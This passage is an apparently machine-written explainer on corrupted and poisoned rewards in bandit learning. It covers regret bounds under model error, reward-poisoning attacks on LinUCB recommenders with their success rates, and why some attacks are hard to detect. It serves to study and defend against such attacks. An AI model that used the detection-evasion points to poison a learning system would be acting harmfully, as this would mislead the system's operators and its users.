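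For linear bandits, A and B are both approximately d. With d = 100, T = 1,000,000 and ρ = 1/400, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is 1,000, the regret is at most 200,000 and the corruption is at most 500.

The method tolerates ρ only up to about 1/d. Liu and colleagues also give a specialized algorithm with regret of about d√T for ρ up to order 1/√d. In 100 dimensions, this raises the tolerance from about 0.01 to about 0.1. They prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a logarithmic factor, which disproves an earlier conjecture that an algorithm could tolerate a constant ρ in any dimension.

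The earlier example of 20,000 nearly perpendicular vectors in 1,000 dimensions shows why a constant ρ is too large. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the good action and 0 for the others. The linear model is then exact on the good action and off by at most 0.2 times the gap on every other action, so ρ = 0.2. The learner still has at most a 50% chance of finding the good action in 10,000 rounds.

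A similar result holds for linear MDPs. For each policy, Liu and colleagues add up the total variation errors in the transition probabilities along an episode. If the expected sum is at most ρ times the policy's shortfall in value, and ρ is at most of order 1/(dH), the regret is of order √(d³H²T). With d = 10 and H = 10, ρ can be about 0.01.

This condition suits imperfect models but not attackers, because it requires zero error on the best action, and the attacks of Jun and colleagues work by lowering that action's reward.

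### Costs that no total includes

The cost of posting fake ratings depends on the number of accounts the attacker buys, not on C. If 40 accounts each post 25 ratings that are off by 0.75, C is 750. If the site closes each account after five false ratings, C is only 150 for the same 40 accounts. With d = 16, the corruption term dC falls from 12,000 to 2,400 without any change to the learning algorithm.

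Each change can also take the attacker almost no effort. In another experiment by Garcelon and colleagues, the attacker controls one user's device and can alter only that user's features. With 100 equally common users, this affects about 10,000 of a million rounds. The attacker tries to make the learner recommend the worst item for this user. Against LinUCB, the success rate rose from 0.07% to 88.3% on synthetic data and from 0.39% to 99.99% on MovieLens. The total change grows in proportion to T, but the attacker has to infect the device only once.

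Totals also leave out the risk of detection. According to Garcelon and colleagues, their attack with fresh noise is hard to detect without prior knowledge of the rewards, because the false rewards look like those of an ordinary bandit problem. Attacks whose false rewards drift over time are easier to detect by comparing an arm's older and newer average rewards. Two attacks with the same C can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to go undetected long enough to do damage.

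These attack studies offer little evidence about deployed systems. Jun and colleagues used simulations, as did Liu and Shroff, while Garcelon and colleagues used synthetic data and recorded ratings. None of them attacked a running recommender or measured what an attacker would have to spend. Garcelon and colleagues note that intercepting rewards in transit may hardly be feasible, because authentication and encryption usually protect the connection. Zhang and colleagues cite a real case in which a small group of Twitter users taught a chatbot to make offensive remarks, but do not estimate its corruption level.

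A defender therefore has to set the limit from its own records. If an audit confirms 300 false ratings that were each off by 0.75, and earlier tests suggest that auditors find about half of all false ratings, C is about 450. This estimate is based on past attackers, and a new attacker may have more accounts.
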